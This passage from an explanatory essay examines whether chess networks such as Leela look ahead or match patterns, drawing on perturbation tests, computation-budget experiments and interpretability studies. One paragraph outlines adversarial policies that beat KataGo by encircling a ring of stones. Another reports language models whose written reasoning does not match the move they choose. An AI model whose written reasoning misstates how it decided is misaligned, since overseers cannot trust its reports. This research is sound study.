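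But the bishop no longer guards d8. If White starts with the rook check there, the black rook has to take, White's second rook takes back, and this time it is mate. The king can't leave the back rank, and no black piece can capture on d8 or block on e8, f8 or g8.

Positions A and B have the same material, and each has a mate in two that starts with a check and leaves Black one legal reply. The knight sacrifice is correct in A, and the back-rank attack is correct in B. A player who always prefers one of these moves gets only one position right, so they fail the pair if the experimenter requires both answers. A player who chose between the two moves by tossing a coin would solve the pair 25% of the time. An engine should still confirm both mates and check that no third move wins.

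The move probabilities allow a finer measurement. Let *s* be the knight sacrifice and *r* the rook check, and let π_A and π_B be the policy's probabilities in the two positions:

*D* = ln(π_A(*s*) / π_A(*r*)) − ln(π_B(*s*) / π_B(*r*))

A constant preference for one of the moves cancels out, so a network that ignores the bishop's position has a *D* of 0. Suppose another network gives the sacrifice 60% and the rook check 20% in A, and 50% and 40% in B. The sacrifice is its top move in both positions, but *D* is 0.88, so the network responded to the bishop's position.

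The test also needs a control in which the bishop moves without changing the answer. On c7, the bishop still guards d8 and can't reach the h-file between the rook and the king, so the knight sacrifice remains best. If the network's preference changed as much for c7 as for c1, the network would be reacting to any unfamiliar arrangement rather than to the bishop's effect on the line.

### One-piece changes on ordinary puzzles

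Razlighi and colleagues ran a test like this on a large scale. In each puzzle, they removed one piece other than a king or moved it to an empty neighboring square, leaving the start and end squares of the original answer unchanged. They then used Stockfish 19, searching to depth 18, to identify changed boards where the original move was still clearly best, which served as controls, and boards where a different move was now clearly best.

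| Player | Keeps its move when the best move stays | Keeps its move when the best move changes | Finds the new best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, 20 steps | 82.3% | 35.3% | 39.5% |
| Image model, one step | 94.7% | 35.9% | 43.6% |
| Video model, one step | 95.8% | 37.0% | 45.5% |
| Copy nearest position | 36.2% | 32.1% | 6.7% |
| Most common of 16 nearest | 56.5% | 48.1% | 12.5% |

A random legal move is the new best move 5.1% of the time. The image model keeps its original move 47 percentage points more often when the change to the position leaves that move right than when it makes it wrong. The copying programs keep theirs almost as often in either case. This is much stronger evidence against the image model copying whole boards than a high puzzle score could be.

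The image model also plays the old move on more than a third of the boards where it is no longer best, and on another quarter it plays neither the old move nor the new best one. Randomness in its drawing process doesn't explain why it plays the old move. Reading the answer after one drawing step removes most of that randomness and makes the model much steadier on the control boards, but it still plays the old move just as often.

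How bad this is depends on how much worse the old move is than the new best move. "Clearly best" means only that another move is better, so some of the old moves may still win, as in the first of Sheridan and Reingold's problems. The same seems true of an example that Razlighi and colleagues discuss in detail. The original solution is a rook sacrifice that forces mate in three. After they add a white bishop on c3, the queen can mate at once on h8, and the model switches to that move. The sacrifice probably still wins, and a mate in one is the easiest kind of move to recognize. Grouping the boards by how much expected score the old move loses would show how often the model blunders.

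The simple rule from earlier sections would also be a useful comparison. Removing a piece from a position often leaves another piece undefended, and the new best move may just be to capture it. A model could find many such moves without following a line.

The test measures something that ordinary puzzle accuracy misses. After training on one million puzzles, the video model solved 41.7% of ordinary puzzles, and a language model that read the board as text solved 40.9%. Their results on the control boards were also nearly equal. But when the best move changed, the language model still played the old move 65.6% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the video model. The video model had learned to draw whole lines of play, which may have taught it what its moves depend on. Its training also included more positions, since each line includes the boards that follow the first move.

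The video model also draws a predicted reply from the opponent, which the experimenters compared with the opponent's actual best reply. The drawn reply was the best one 51.4% of the time after a correct first move, but only 28.6% of the time after a wrong one. After a wrong first move, the drawn reply also left the model's side with a win probability 35.9 percentage points higher than the best reply would have. Razlighi and colleagues call this wishful thinking. When it erred, the model may have been completing a familiar pattern in which the move works. But the comparison isn't quite even, because the best reply to a wrong move is usually a refutation, and refutations may be harder to find than ordinary replies.

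### Sacrifices and puzzles that defy intuition

A sacrifice seems a natural test of calculation because it gives up material now for a later gain. In one puzzle from the same study, White can take an undefended rook. The image model instead offers its queen on f7, offers it again on f8, and then mates with a rook. On the 699 sacrifice puzzles that give up material on the first move, the video model finds that move 52.6% of the time and the image model 48.2%, while neither the simple rule nor a copying program exceeds 26.6%.

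These players learned from puzzles, though, and in puzzles a surprising sacrifice is usually right. A model could do well on them by learning what sound sacrifices look like, or even by learning to prefer sacrifices in general. That preference would hurt its play in ordinary games, as BT4's losses after puzzle training suggest. A test should therefore pair each position where a sacrifice works with a closely matching one where the same sacrifice fails.

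Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, offer a way to produce more positions in which the first impression is wrong. They measure how counterintuitive a position is by comparing an engine's evaluations after shallow and deep searches. If *V*ₜ is the evaluation after a search of size *t*, and *V*_T the evaluation after the deepest search, two of their measures are

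gap = |*V*_T − *V*₀| and critical point = the smallest *t* for which |*V*_T − *V*ₜ| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The final score combines several measures from Stockfish and AlphaZero, but the depth at which Stockfish first finds the solution counts most. In practice, then, "counterintuitive" largely means a high required search depth.

The team trained a network on 4.4 million Lichess puzzles to generate new positions, then trained it further with a reward for positions that had a single solution and a high enough score. The share of generated positions that qualified rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, compared with 2.1% in the Lichess data. Without a filter for variety, the generator tended to repeat the same high-scoring puzzle.

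In one position, White gives a rook check that leaves both rooks undefended. The black king takes one, and White retreats the queen to the far corner, letting Black take the other. The queen and bishop then finish the attack alone. A position like this is useful because no capture or direct threat explains the queen move.

Such puzzles also suit behavioral tests because the generator stays fairly close to Lichess positions and can't add extra queens or knights, so unfamiliar material is less likely to explain a failure. However, every puzzle in the collection has a brilliant solution, which gives an advantage to a player that favors strange moves. Testing whether the player can tell when such a move works would require changed versions of the puzzles in which the brilliant move loses.

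### Searchers fall for familiar moves too

Plaskett's Puzzle shows how badly a hard composition can mislead a player that searches. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970, and the grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other strong players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. White is behind in material and starts with a knight check on f6. White has to give up the knight two moves later, and the mate comes much later.

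In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested Stockfish 14 and the Leela of that time on a corrected version with a forced mate in 15. Stockfish needed 24 minutes and a nominal depth of 37 to find the first move. It saves time by searching less deeply after moves that look bad, and the knight sacrifice looks bad because other moves leave White with more material.

Leela had not found the mate after examining 60 million positions. Its policy gave a knight capture on e3 a probability of 15.8% and the winning check 7.4%. In the search that followed, 92.5% of the effort went to the capture and only 7.4% to the check. After the experimenters played the first move for it, Leela found the mate within 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. Leela could search the winning line efficiently, but its learned policy had directed most of the search to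 the capture. Both engines are now several versions old, so these results show how a search can go wrong but don't measure how current engines perform.

Go provides a similar example at a much higher level of play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading open Go program, while KataGo searched at superhuman settings. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of connected stones, then gradually encircles the ring. KataGo treats the group as safe until it is too late, although humans can learn to see the danger and even carry out the attack themselves. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses: training on such positions, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some of these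 defenses stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers defeated all of them.

Falling for a familiar pattern is therefore weak evidence that a player doesn't search, at least when the refutation is long or the right move looks very unlikely. The minimal pair above needs little search, because Black has only one legal reply to each check and the whole knight line takes four plies, including the bishop's block. A search of a few hundred positions should solve it unless the policy gives one of the two checks almost no probability. If a network fails many pairs this simple but solves them with a small search attached, it probably isn't following the lines in a single pass. It may still compute the right move internally and then discard it, as reports about Leela's middle layers suggest.

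### Many pairs and deeper refutations

A network could solve the minimal pair by learning two exceptions, one for bishops that can reach h6 and another for back-rank squares with two defenders. This would be very fine-grained pattern recognition, so solving a single pair doesn't show that the network looks ahead.

Using many unrelated pairs makes this explanation less plausible. A thousand pairs made by rearranging the queenside around one mating attack mostly test the same exception. Suppose an experimenter builds 1,000 pairs from 50 combinations, and the network gets all the pairs from a combination either right or wrong. With a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points, the same as for 50 independent pairs, rather than the ±3 points for 1,000 independent pairs. The reasons the familiar move fails should also vary. In some pairs a piece could block the final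 check, while in others the king has an extra escape square, a defender can capture the mating piece, or the opponent has a check of their own.

The experimenter should also vary the depth of the refutation. Two networks might each solve 70% of the pairs overall, but one solves 70% whether the refutation comes on the second, fourth or sixth ply, while the other solves 95%, 75% and 40% at those depths. The first result suggests that the network relies on learned exceptions that have little to do with length, and the second suggests a limit on how far the network can follow a line. As in the earlier test of mate length, the experimenter has to match the groups for how common the motifs and refutations are.

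A third experiment by Bilalić and colleagues suggests a way to catch a player that has memorized an exception without calculating the line. They recruited 12 specialists in one opening. In the first position, a standard plan worked. In the second, a bishop on a different square made that plan bad. The third kept the bishop there but had a knight moved and a few other changes, so the plan worked again. Everyone solved the first two problems. Four of the five grandmasters solved the third. None of the other seven players did, though most of those seven considered the right plan before rejecting it.

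In position B, likewise, moving White's pawn from f2 to e3 closes the bishop's path from c1 to h6, and moving Black's knight from a6 to c6 gives d8 a second defender. The knight sacrifice now mates again, and the back-rank attack fails. A network that has learned to reject the sacrifice whenever a bishop stands on that diagonal will still reject it, while one that calculates the line will find that the bishop can't reach h6.

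## Changing how much computation the player may use

The tests so far change the position, but an experimenter can also keep the position fixed and change how long the player may work on it. In position B of the previous section, a player who calculates might need a few extra seconds to reach the bishop's block on h6, and would then reject the knight sacrifice. A player who relies on recognition either notices the bishop at once or doesn't, so the extra seconds should change little. With more time, the results of a player who calculates should therefore keep improving, especially when the answer lies deep in the line, while those of a player who relies on recognition should level off early.

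### Speed chess

Psychologists studied limits on thinking time in people first. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared players' ratings with their results in three samples of blitz tournaments. Blitz players had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time, or about 7.5 seconds per move according to the press release reposted in The Chess Drum's *Does Speed Kill?* (2004). Blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings, a correlation of 0.9. Burns concluded that fast processes such as recognition explain much of the difference in skill between players, though he called search undoubtedly important.

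A correlation can stay high even when lack of time removes much of the stronger player's advantage. Suppose three players rated 2000, 2200 and 2400 perform like players rated 2100, 2200 and 2300 in blitz. The two sets of ratings correlate perfectly, but every gap has halved, and a player who used to score 76% against the next player down now scores 64%.

*The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas, 2007) compared games played at different speeds, first on an online server and then in world championship matches. In both studies, differences in skill predicted results less well as time limits got shorter. Burns had also expected shorter time limits to narrow the gap in performance between players, but he predicted and found a weaker effect among stronger players. Van Harreveld and colleagues concluded that slow processes matter at least as much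 to strong players as to weak ones. Random slips could also explain this pattern, because hurried players of any strength sometimes leave a piece undefended, which makes results harder to predict.

Chabris and Hearst (2003) counted mistakes instead of results. They compared six years of rapid and blindfold games from a tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters played both kinds at about the same speed, with slower classical games between the same players. A move counted as a blunder if a chess program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice. *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) later repeated the count for the Monaco games with a newer engine and added six more years.

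| Games | Time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves (Chabris and Hearst) | Blunders per 1,000 moves (Jeremic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 | – |
| Rapid, 1993–1998 | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 | 7.21 |
| Blindfold, 1993–1998 | About the same as rapid | 7.63 | 9.02 |
| Rapid, 2002–2007 | About the same | – | 5.84 |
| Blindfold, 2002–2007 | About the same | – | 8.42 |

Chabris and Hearst took the rise in the blunder rate from 5.02 to 6.85 as evidence that search matters more than recognition theories had claimed. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. The players made only 36.5% more blunders with less than a sixth of the time, and he argued that the increase would have been larger if they depended on search.

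Gobet's argument assumes that the number of positions a player examines is proportional to thinking time. Even if it is, search depth falls much more slowly than thinking time. A player who considers three moves at every ply has to examine three times as many positions to see one ply further, so cutting the time to a sixth reduces the depth by ln 6 / ln 3, or about 1.6 plies. Most moves in a game don't depend on those last 1.6 plies, so a modest rise in blunders fits search about as well as recognition. Gobet also says that recognition theories predict somewhat worse play with less time, because players recognize patterns in the positions they imagine as well as in the one on the board.

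Practice makes the figures harder to interpret. The blunder rate in rapid games fell by 19% between the two periods, although the time limits were about the same. Jeremic and colleagues suggest that players adapted after tournaments adopted faster time limits in 2000. How much worse people play with less time therefore seems to depend partly on how fast they usually play.

A similar dispute concerns the former world champion Garry Kasparov, who played simultaneous games against four to eight members of national teams. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, found that he played only slightly below his usual level and attributed this to recognition. Van Harreveld and colleagues point out that the drop was about 100 rating points, enough to take him from first in the world to around tenth. Neither side had said in advance how large a drop its theory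 implied, so both could claim the result as support.

### Positions where more thought changes the move

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, avoided averaging over whole games. They looked for positions that had occurred thousands of times on Lichess and measured how much a deeper search would improve the choice of move in each:

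Δ*U* = *U*(best move after deep search) − *U*(best move after shallow search)

Here *U* is the chance of winning after a move, as estimated by the deep search. Stockfish ran the shallow search at depth 1 and the deep search at depth 15. In one position, both searches gave the same move, so Δ*U* was 0. In the other, the deep search gave a different move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. The team had more than 12,000 human moves for each position, from games at many speeds.

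Extra time helped people find better moves in the second position but not in the first. Weaker players had some room to improve in the first position, since they played worse moves there than stronger players, but extra time hardly helped them. Calculation would produce this pattern, and none of the studies of whole games could have shown it.

The evidence comes from only two positions, and some players may have known them already. The improvement soon leveled off, and weaker players gained the most. Strong players might have gained less because they recognized the answer, or because they calculated it within the first few seconds. A small gain from extra time is therefore weak evidence against calculation unless the problem is too deep for the player to solve in the shorter time.

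### When the player has no clock

A network like BT4 performs the same amount of arithmetic for every position, so neither waiting longer nor running it again changes its move. The closest substitute for giving it more computation is the earlier comparison between the network alone and the same network with search, made separately at each required search depth.

Gains in percentage points can be misleading here because easy puzzles leave so little room for improvement. Suppose search raises accuracy from 98% to 99% on shallow puzzles and from 60% to 80% on deep ones. The gain is 20 times as large on the deep puzzles, but search has halved the failures in both groups. A better measure is the share of failures removed:

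*R* = (accuracy with more computation − accuracy with less) / (1 − accuracy with less)

*R* is 50% for both groups in this example, so the larger gain on deep puzzles wouldn't show that search helps more as puzzles get deeper. When there are very few failures, as with BT4 on mates in one, *R* is too uncertain to use.

The search also lets the network evaluate several closely related positions, which can cancel out random errors. An experimenter can estimate this effect by averaging the network's outputs for a position and its mirror image, leaving out positions where castling is possible. Averaging uses twice the computation without looking at any future position. If averaging removes almost as many failures as a search of two positions, the benefit of a search that small probably doesn't come from following lines.

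This experiment varies the computation done outside the network, so it measures what the network does not compute in a single pass. Varying the computation inside the network requires a different kind of network.

### Extra steps before the first move

A recurrent network carries its internal state from one step to the next, so it can keep computing while the board stays the same. Guez and colleagues (2019) used this property in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Their main test was Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

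"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" (Guez et al., 2019) proposed judging planning by whether a network generalizes to new Sokoban puzzles, how much training data it needs, and whether it can use additional thinking time. When the network had to wait a few steps before its first move, it solved more puzzles, even though nobody had programmed it to search.

A follow-up, *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024), tracked the benefit of extra computation steps during training. The benefit appeared early, then slowly faded on easier levels but not on harder ones. The network also often made pointless moves at the start of a level, and made fewer when the experimenters gave it extra steps. It seems to have learned to use these moves to gain time to compute.

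The difference between easy and hard levels is consistent with calculation, but recognition could also benefit from extra steps. If each step passes information only between nearby squares, the network may need several steps to relate a box on one side of the room to a wall on the other. A chess version of the experiment would have to vary the distance between the important pieces independently of the number of plies in the solution. For example, a rook may give mate in one from across the board, while a mate in four may involve only the pieces around the king.

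### Why more denoising steps made the moves worse

Experimenters can also vary how much computation the image model of Razlighi and colleagues uses, because it refines its picture of the board over successive denoising steps. It finds the right move in 62.5% of puzzles when the experimenters read its answer after one step, but in only 56.0% after 20. Their video model's accuracy falls from 63.9% after one step to 56.4% after 30.

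This looks like a player that gets worse the longer it thinks, but the explanation lies in how the steps produce a move. Training gives the model a probability π(*m*) for each move *m*. If *I*ₘ is the picture with that move marked on it, the ideal picture after the first step is the average

Σ π(*m*) × *I*ₘ

After one step, the model's picture blends all the candidate moves, with the strongest marks on the most probable one. The later steps turn this blend into a picture of a single move, which the model picks roughly in proportion to its probability. If the model gives the right move a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%, reading the strongest marks after one step gives the right answer every time, while the full process gives it only about 60% of the time.

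The team also ran the full process several times on each puzzle and took the most common answer. This helped about as much as stopping after one step.

| Puzzles | 20 steps | One step | 20 steps, most common answer | Share of failures removed by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56.0% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 18% |
| Far from the training data | 50.4% | 56.6% | 58.7% | 17% |
| Sacrifices | 46.3% | 51.7% | 54.9% | 16% |

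Voting uses several times as much computation without comparing any lines of play, so the improvement isn't evidence of calculation. It removes a slightly smaller share of failures on the harder puzzles. But its gain in percentage points is largest on the sacrifices, where accuracy is lowest, so an experimenter who looked only at percentage points might conclude that extra thought was helping with hard tactics.

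Razlighi and colleagues conclude that the model settles on a move within the first few denoising steps and refines it in the rest. Any look-ahead would have to come from training rather than from extra steps, which fits the earlier finding that learning to draw whole lines improves the video model's first moves. The denoising result shows that extra steps don't let this model examine more lines, but it doesn't show what happens within a step, so it doesn't rule out look-ahead.

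### Language models that write before they move

A language model that writes out its reasoning can use much more computation than in a single pass. It runs once for each token it writes, and every run can use what it has written so far. It could write down a line of moves, find a refutation and try another move.

We have to compare the same model with different limits on its reasoning to measure the benefit of more reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues tested GPT-5 this way and found that it lost far fewer centipawns with moderate reasoning than with minimal reasoning. However, they graded their positions by familiarity rather than by depth, so the improvement could come from calculation or from keeping better track of the pieces.

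Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) offers a better starting point. It contains 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. A program generates them by playing six random moves for each side, then having Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then finds positions where the weaker version missed the only best move, and the program discards the most obvious captures. Every model scored below 40% when the benchmark appeared in December 2025, but much stronger models have come out since.

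Five people also tried 20 of the puzzles each. The two best players got 75%, and one of them, rated 2400, spent an average of two minutes per puzzle. The two slowest spent more than six minutes and got 47% and 40%. The extra time presumably didn't lower their scores. Weaker players need more time, so comparing different players or models can make extra thinking look harmful.

Models can write up to a million tokens per puzzle. An audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Anthropic's Claude often ran out of tokens without submitting a move. These failures could look like a limit on calculation if models write more on harder positions. In the second version of the benchmark, a model that uses up its budget must answer immediately at its lowest reasoning setting, and Epoch AI records which answers were forced.

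One hundred puzzles are too few to measure how the benefit of reasoning changes with depth. If 30% of the answers changed between right and wrong when the budget changed, the gain on 50 shallow or 50 deep puzzles would have a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points, and the difference between the two gains would have one of about ±21. With 1,000 puzzles in each group, the margin on the difference would be about ±5. A set of this size is practical because the program that makes the puzzles is public and finds a suitable position in roughly one of every five games.

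### Did the written line determine the move?

Even if reasoning helps, the moves a model writes down may not be the reason for its choice. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on chess in several ways. One version first learned to name the best move immediately. Another first learned to write out the best line for four to six plies and estimate how much it would gain. Both were then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded good answers and let the model reason in writing.

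The two versions were about equally strong, but the version trained on single moves often wrote reasoning that was inconsistent with the move it chose, while the version trained on lines gave reasoning that matched its moves. Their similar strength suggests that much of the single-move version's skill didn't depend on its written analysis. The team also tried training on written tree searches, which a program produced by comparing several lines and explaining which ones to reject. This helped less than training on bare moves or lines, so practice in writing out a search doesn't necessarily make a model good at using one.

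Consistent reasoning doesn't prove calculation either. A model might recognize the knight move to g6 at once, then write the capture and the rook mate as an explanation. An experimenter can check this by changing the text before the model answers. In position B, the model might write that the bishop blocks on h6 and that the sacrifice therefore fails. The experimenter deletes the block, lets the model continue without rewriting the line, and sees whether it now plays the sacrifice. If it still plays the rook check, the written refutation probably didn't decide the move.

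Another control replaces the analysis with the same amount of irrelevant text. The model still runs as many times as before, but has no written line of moves to use. If accuracy stays the same, the contents of the analysis weren't responsible for the gain. But unfamiliar text in the prompt can also disrupt a model, so a drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. The experimenter should also try replacing the analysis with true statements about the current position, such as which pieces attack which squares.

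### What kind of gain would count

If a player calculates, extra computation should help most with lines that were too long for the smaller budget but fit within the larger one. Suppose a small budget lets a player follow lines for three plies and a larger one for seven. The larger budget should help most with mates in three and four, which take five and seven plies. The player could already find mates in one and two, and a mate in five is still too long. If an even larger budget allows nine plies, mates in five should improve next. Testing several budgets would show whether the gains move to longer lines in this way.

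There is no reason to expect averaging to produce this pattern. Averaging helps when the player already favors the right move but sometimes picks another by chance, which can happen at any depth. It doesn't help when the player gives the right move a low probability. If a model gives the winning sacrifice a 5% chance and a plain capture 60%, taking more votes only makes the capture more likely to be chosen. The image model found the right move in at least one of eight full runs on 85.4% of puzzles, while voting chose it on 63.8%. In many puzzles, then, the model sometimes produced the winning move but more often produced something else. A player that could follow and compare the lines might have picked the winning move.

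The most informative puzzles are therefore those where the right move starts with a low probability. An experimenter could select them with one set of runs at the small budget, then measure both budgets with fresh runs, so that unlucky runs aren't mistaken for low probabilities. If extra computation often makes the right move the most probable one, and does so at greater depths as the budget grows, averaging can't explain the result. Better recognition still could, if the extra steps let the player notice more features of the position. To reduce that possibility, the experimenter should match the short and long puzzles for motif frequency and for the number of pieces that matter to the solution.

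## What behavior can establish without looking inside the network

Every test so far gives a player some positions and records its moves or evaluations. A general argument holds that no test of this kind can prove how the player chose its moves. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A behavioral test records a player's answers to a finite number of positions.
2. For any finite set of answers, there could be a table that lists them, and a player that reads its moves from the table would answer exactly like one that calculates.
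3. Reading a move from a table involves no look-ahead.
4. Therefore, the answers alone can't prove that the player looked ahead.

The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known version of the second premise in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). An hour-long typed conversation has a limited number of characters, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagined programmers listing every one in which the machine's replies are sensible. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, then types the next line. It would fool a judge for the full hour, but Block compared its intelligence to a toaster's, because the programmers did all the thinking when they made the list.

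Chess has about 10⁴³ positions, so a table of that size could hold the best move for every one. Even an experimenter who tested every position would find no difference between the table and a perfect search program.

The question is what the network does when it chooses a move, and a table does no look-ahead at that point. The third premise therefore holds even though whoever filled in the table must have looked ahead. The networks in these tests also learned from the results of earlier look-ahead, either Stockfish's evaluations or records of Leela's search.

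The argument is valid, but it only rules out proof from answers alone. Some answers may still be good evidence. Block was asking what intelligence is, so he could use a machine that nobody could build as a counterexample. A researcher who wants to know how T82 chooses its moves only has to consider explanations that could be true of T82.

### A habit that looks like a plan

A more realistic problem comes from the two-step task, a popular test for planning in research on how people and animals learn. The player chooses between two options. Suppose the left option usually leads to room 1 and the right option usually leads to room 2, but each sometimes leads to the other room. One room gives rewards more often than the other, and which room that is changes over time.

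Suppose a player goes left, reaches room 2 by the unusual route and finds a reward there. A player who only repeats rewarded actions will go left again, but one who knows how the options lead to the rooms will go right, the usual way to room 2. Researchers have treated this switch as a sign of planning.

Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated learners that make the same switch without planning. One of them treats the end of the last round as a cue for the next choice. Rewards tend to stay in the same room for a while, so after a reward in room 2, going right is likely to be rewarded. The learner picks this up by trial and error, without ever working out where an option leads. Its choices still looked like planning, even under some of the more sophisticated analyses.

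This learner is much closer to the skeptic's account of Leela than Block's machine is. It has a few compact rules that it could realistically learn, and they give the right answer because the task has regularities. In the same way, a network could use a multi-move pattern to play the knight to g6 when a rook can reach h4 and no black piece can interfere. Akam and colleagues found the problem by building specific rivals and running them through the task. The reference players in the chess tests serve the same purpose.

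### What fits inside the network

A look-up table cannot explain how a real chess network plays, because the network has too little memory to store one. T82 has 109 million parameters, which at 32 bits each can store about 3.5 billion bits. Even at one bit per position, the table would be about 3 × 10³³ times too large.

A table of the training positions alone wouldn't fit in the network either. The ChessBench transformers learned from about 15.3 billion labeled moves, and the largest has 270 million parameters. Those parameters can hold little more than half a bit per label, but storing even an arbitrary yes-or-no answer takes one bit. The network must therefore exploit regularities in the labels.

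The amount of computation a network performs limits how much it can search. If every position has 30 legal moves, there are 729 million lines of six plies. The Leela network that Monroe and colleagues tested performs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, or about ten for each of those lines. Ten operations aren't enough to count the pieces on a board, so the network can't be examining every line to that depth. This rules out only exhaustive search, and the network could still follow a few promising lines.

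Controlling the training data makes other explanations implausible. Mészáros and colleagues trained their network without any boards that only a promotion can produce, so it could not have copied its moves on such boards from identical training positions.

These limits do little to rule out multi-move patterns. The conditions for the rook mate on h4 need few parameters and probably few layers, and self-play provides plenty of examples of rook mates. The same is true of a modest form of look-ahead. The calculations therefore leave both of the explanations that people argue about, multi-move patterns and look-ahead.

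*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) distinguishes decision performance, which is how good a player's moves are, from process evidence, which is evidence of how the player arrived at them. Process evidence can be behavioral or internal. A puzzle score measures decision performance, while a minimal pair gives behavioral process evidence because it tests a prediction about what the player's choice depends on.

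Their survey suggests that research has concentrated on decisions. Of 84 groups of related chess studies from 2023 to 2026, 63 examined which move a player selects, 24 examined calculation or search, and 17 examined longer-term planning. The counts are approximate because classifying the studies took judgment and a second person didn't independently classify every one. They also don't show how many of the planning studies looked inside a network, a gap in the scheme that the team acknowledges.

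### Evidence from inside Leela

The main internal evidence comes from Jenner and colleagues, who changed T82's activations while it processed a puzzle. T82 has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They first changed the board slightly, for example by adding or moving a piece, in a way that strongly affected T82's choice but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then ran T82 on the original board and replaced the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the changed board.

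In the running example, the player's second move is the rook move to h4, which gives mate two plies after the knight sacrifice. Across all the puzzles, replacing the numbers for the square of the player's second move had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log-odds of the correct first move, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by an average of 1.88, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Replacing the numbers for the most influential unrelated square lowered the log-odds by an average of 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%.

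The team also traced how this information moves between squares. Transformers pass information through components called attention heads, and one head often carried information from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting this connection to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had a much smaller effect.

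Other heads follow the movements of a particular piece, such as a rook. On longer puzzles, the team blocked these heads from carrying information away from the square of the second move, so that T82 couldn't use them to compute what the piece would do there. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

The team also trained a probe, a small program that reads specific information from a network's activations. It identified the player's second move, two plies ahead, with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of T82 with random parameters, so the probe wasn't computing the move by itself. These results apply to puzzles selected because T82 solves them and a weaker network doesn't.

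A multi-move pattern could produce much the same results. If T82 plays the sacrifice because a rook can reach h4 safely, it has to represent that fact somewhere, and h4 is a natural place. Overwriting h4 would then damage the choice, a head would have to carry the information to g6, and a probe could identify h4 as the important square. The results exclude rules based only on the first move and show that T82 uses what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet. But they don't show that T82 starts with the knight move and follows the line to its end.

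*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), by Diogo Cruz, extended the experiments to longer lines. The head that carries information back from the third ply does something similar from the fifth and seventh when the moves share squares in the right way. This is some evidence of a general mechanism, because a network with separate patterns for short and long combinations would be less likely to reuse the same component. A general pattern that applies at several distances would also explain the reuse.

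Cruz also selected 609 puzzles that had two good first moves and on which T82 was roughly evenly divided between them. Disrupting the square of the follow-up move in one line often made T82 more likely to choose the other line. A network that compared the two lines would behave this way, but so would one that scored two patterns separately and chose the higher-scoring one. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

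Lin and colleagues studied BT4 more broadly by approximating its layers with a large set of simpler components. People could interpret many of these, such as one that represents the squares a bishop controls. They then traced which components affected each candidate move. The pathways for different candidates ran largely in parallel, and the important information gradually collected on the squares where each move starts and ends. So BT4 seems to assess its candidates side by side. Search does this too, but it also requires playing out replies, which a network doesn't need to do to evaluate several moves at once.

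### Puzzles that Leela solves and then forgets

The internal evidence also makes failures harder to interpret. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) asked which move T82 would output if it stopped early. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a given layer and passed the result to the policy head, which gave a full set of move probabilities for every layer.

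In the team's tournament, the early-stopped versions were much weaker than the full network, which was rated 2268. Stopping in the middle layers gave a rating of about 1000, and stopping just before the last layer gave 1670. But the middle layers sometimes had the right answer to puzzles that the full network got wrong, which the paper calls forgotten puzzles.

In one position, Black can win by giving up a rook on g4. Partway through the network, the sacrifice had a probability of 88%. In the final output it had 12%, behind two safer rook moves at 40% and 23%. An experimenter who saw only the final output would record that the network failed to find the combination.

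To study such cases, the team selected 8,648 Lichess puzzles using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, but required the right move to be the top choice in some earlier layer and not in the output. T82 also had to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the position arose, so it could finish these combinations if the first move was played for it.

The failures have a clear pattern. Of the selected puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. The correct first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%, but T82 plays a quiet move in 68.3%. The lines end in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, about half of which are mates in two.

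The table compares the forgotten puzzles with 23,601 puzzles that passed similar filters and that T82 solved.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of the solution just before the last layer | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the solution in the output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Average win probability in the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Average win probability after the solution's first move | 75.6% | 88.6% |
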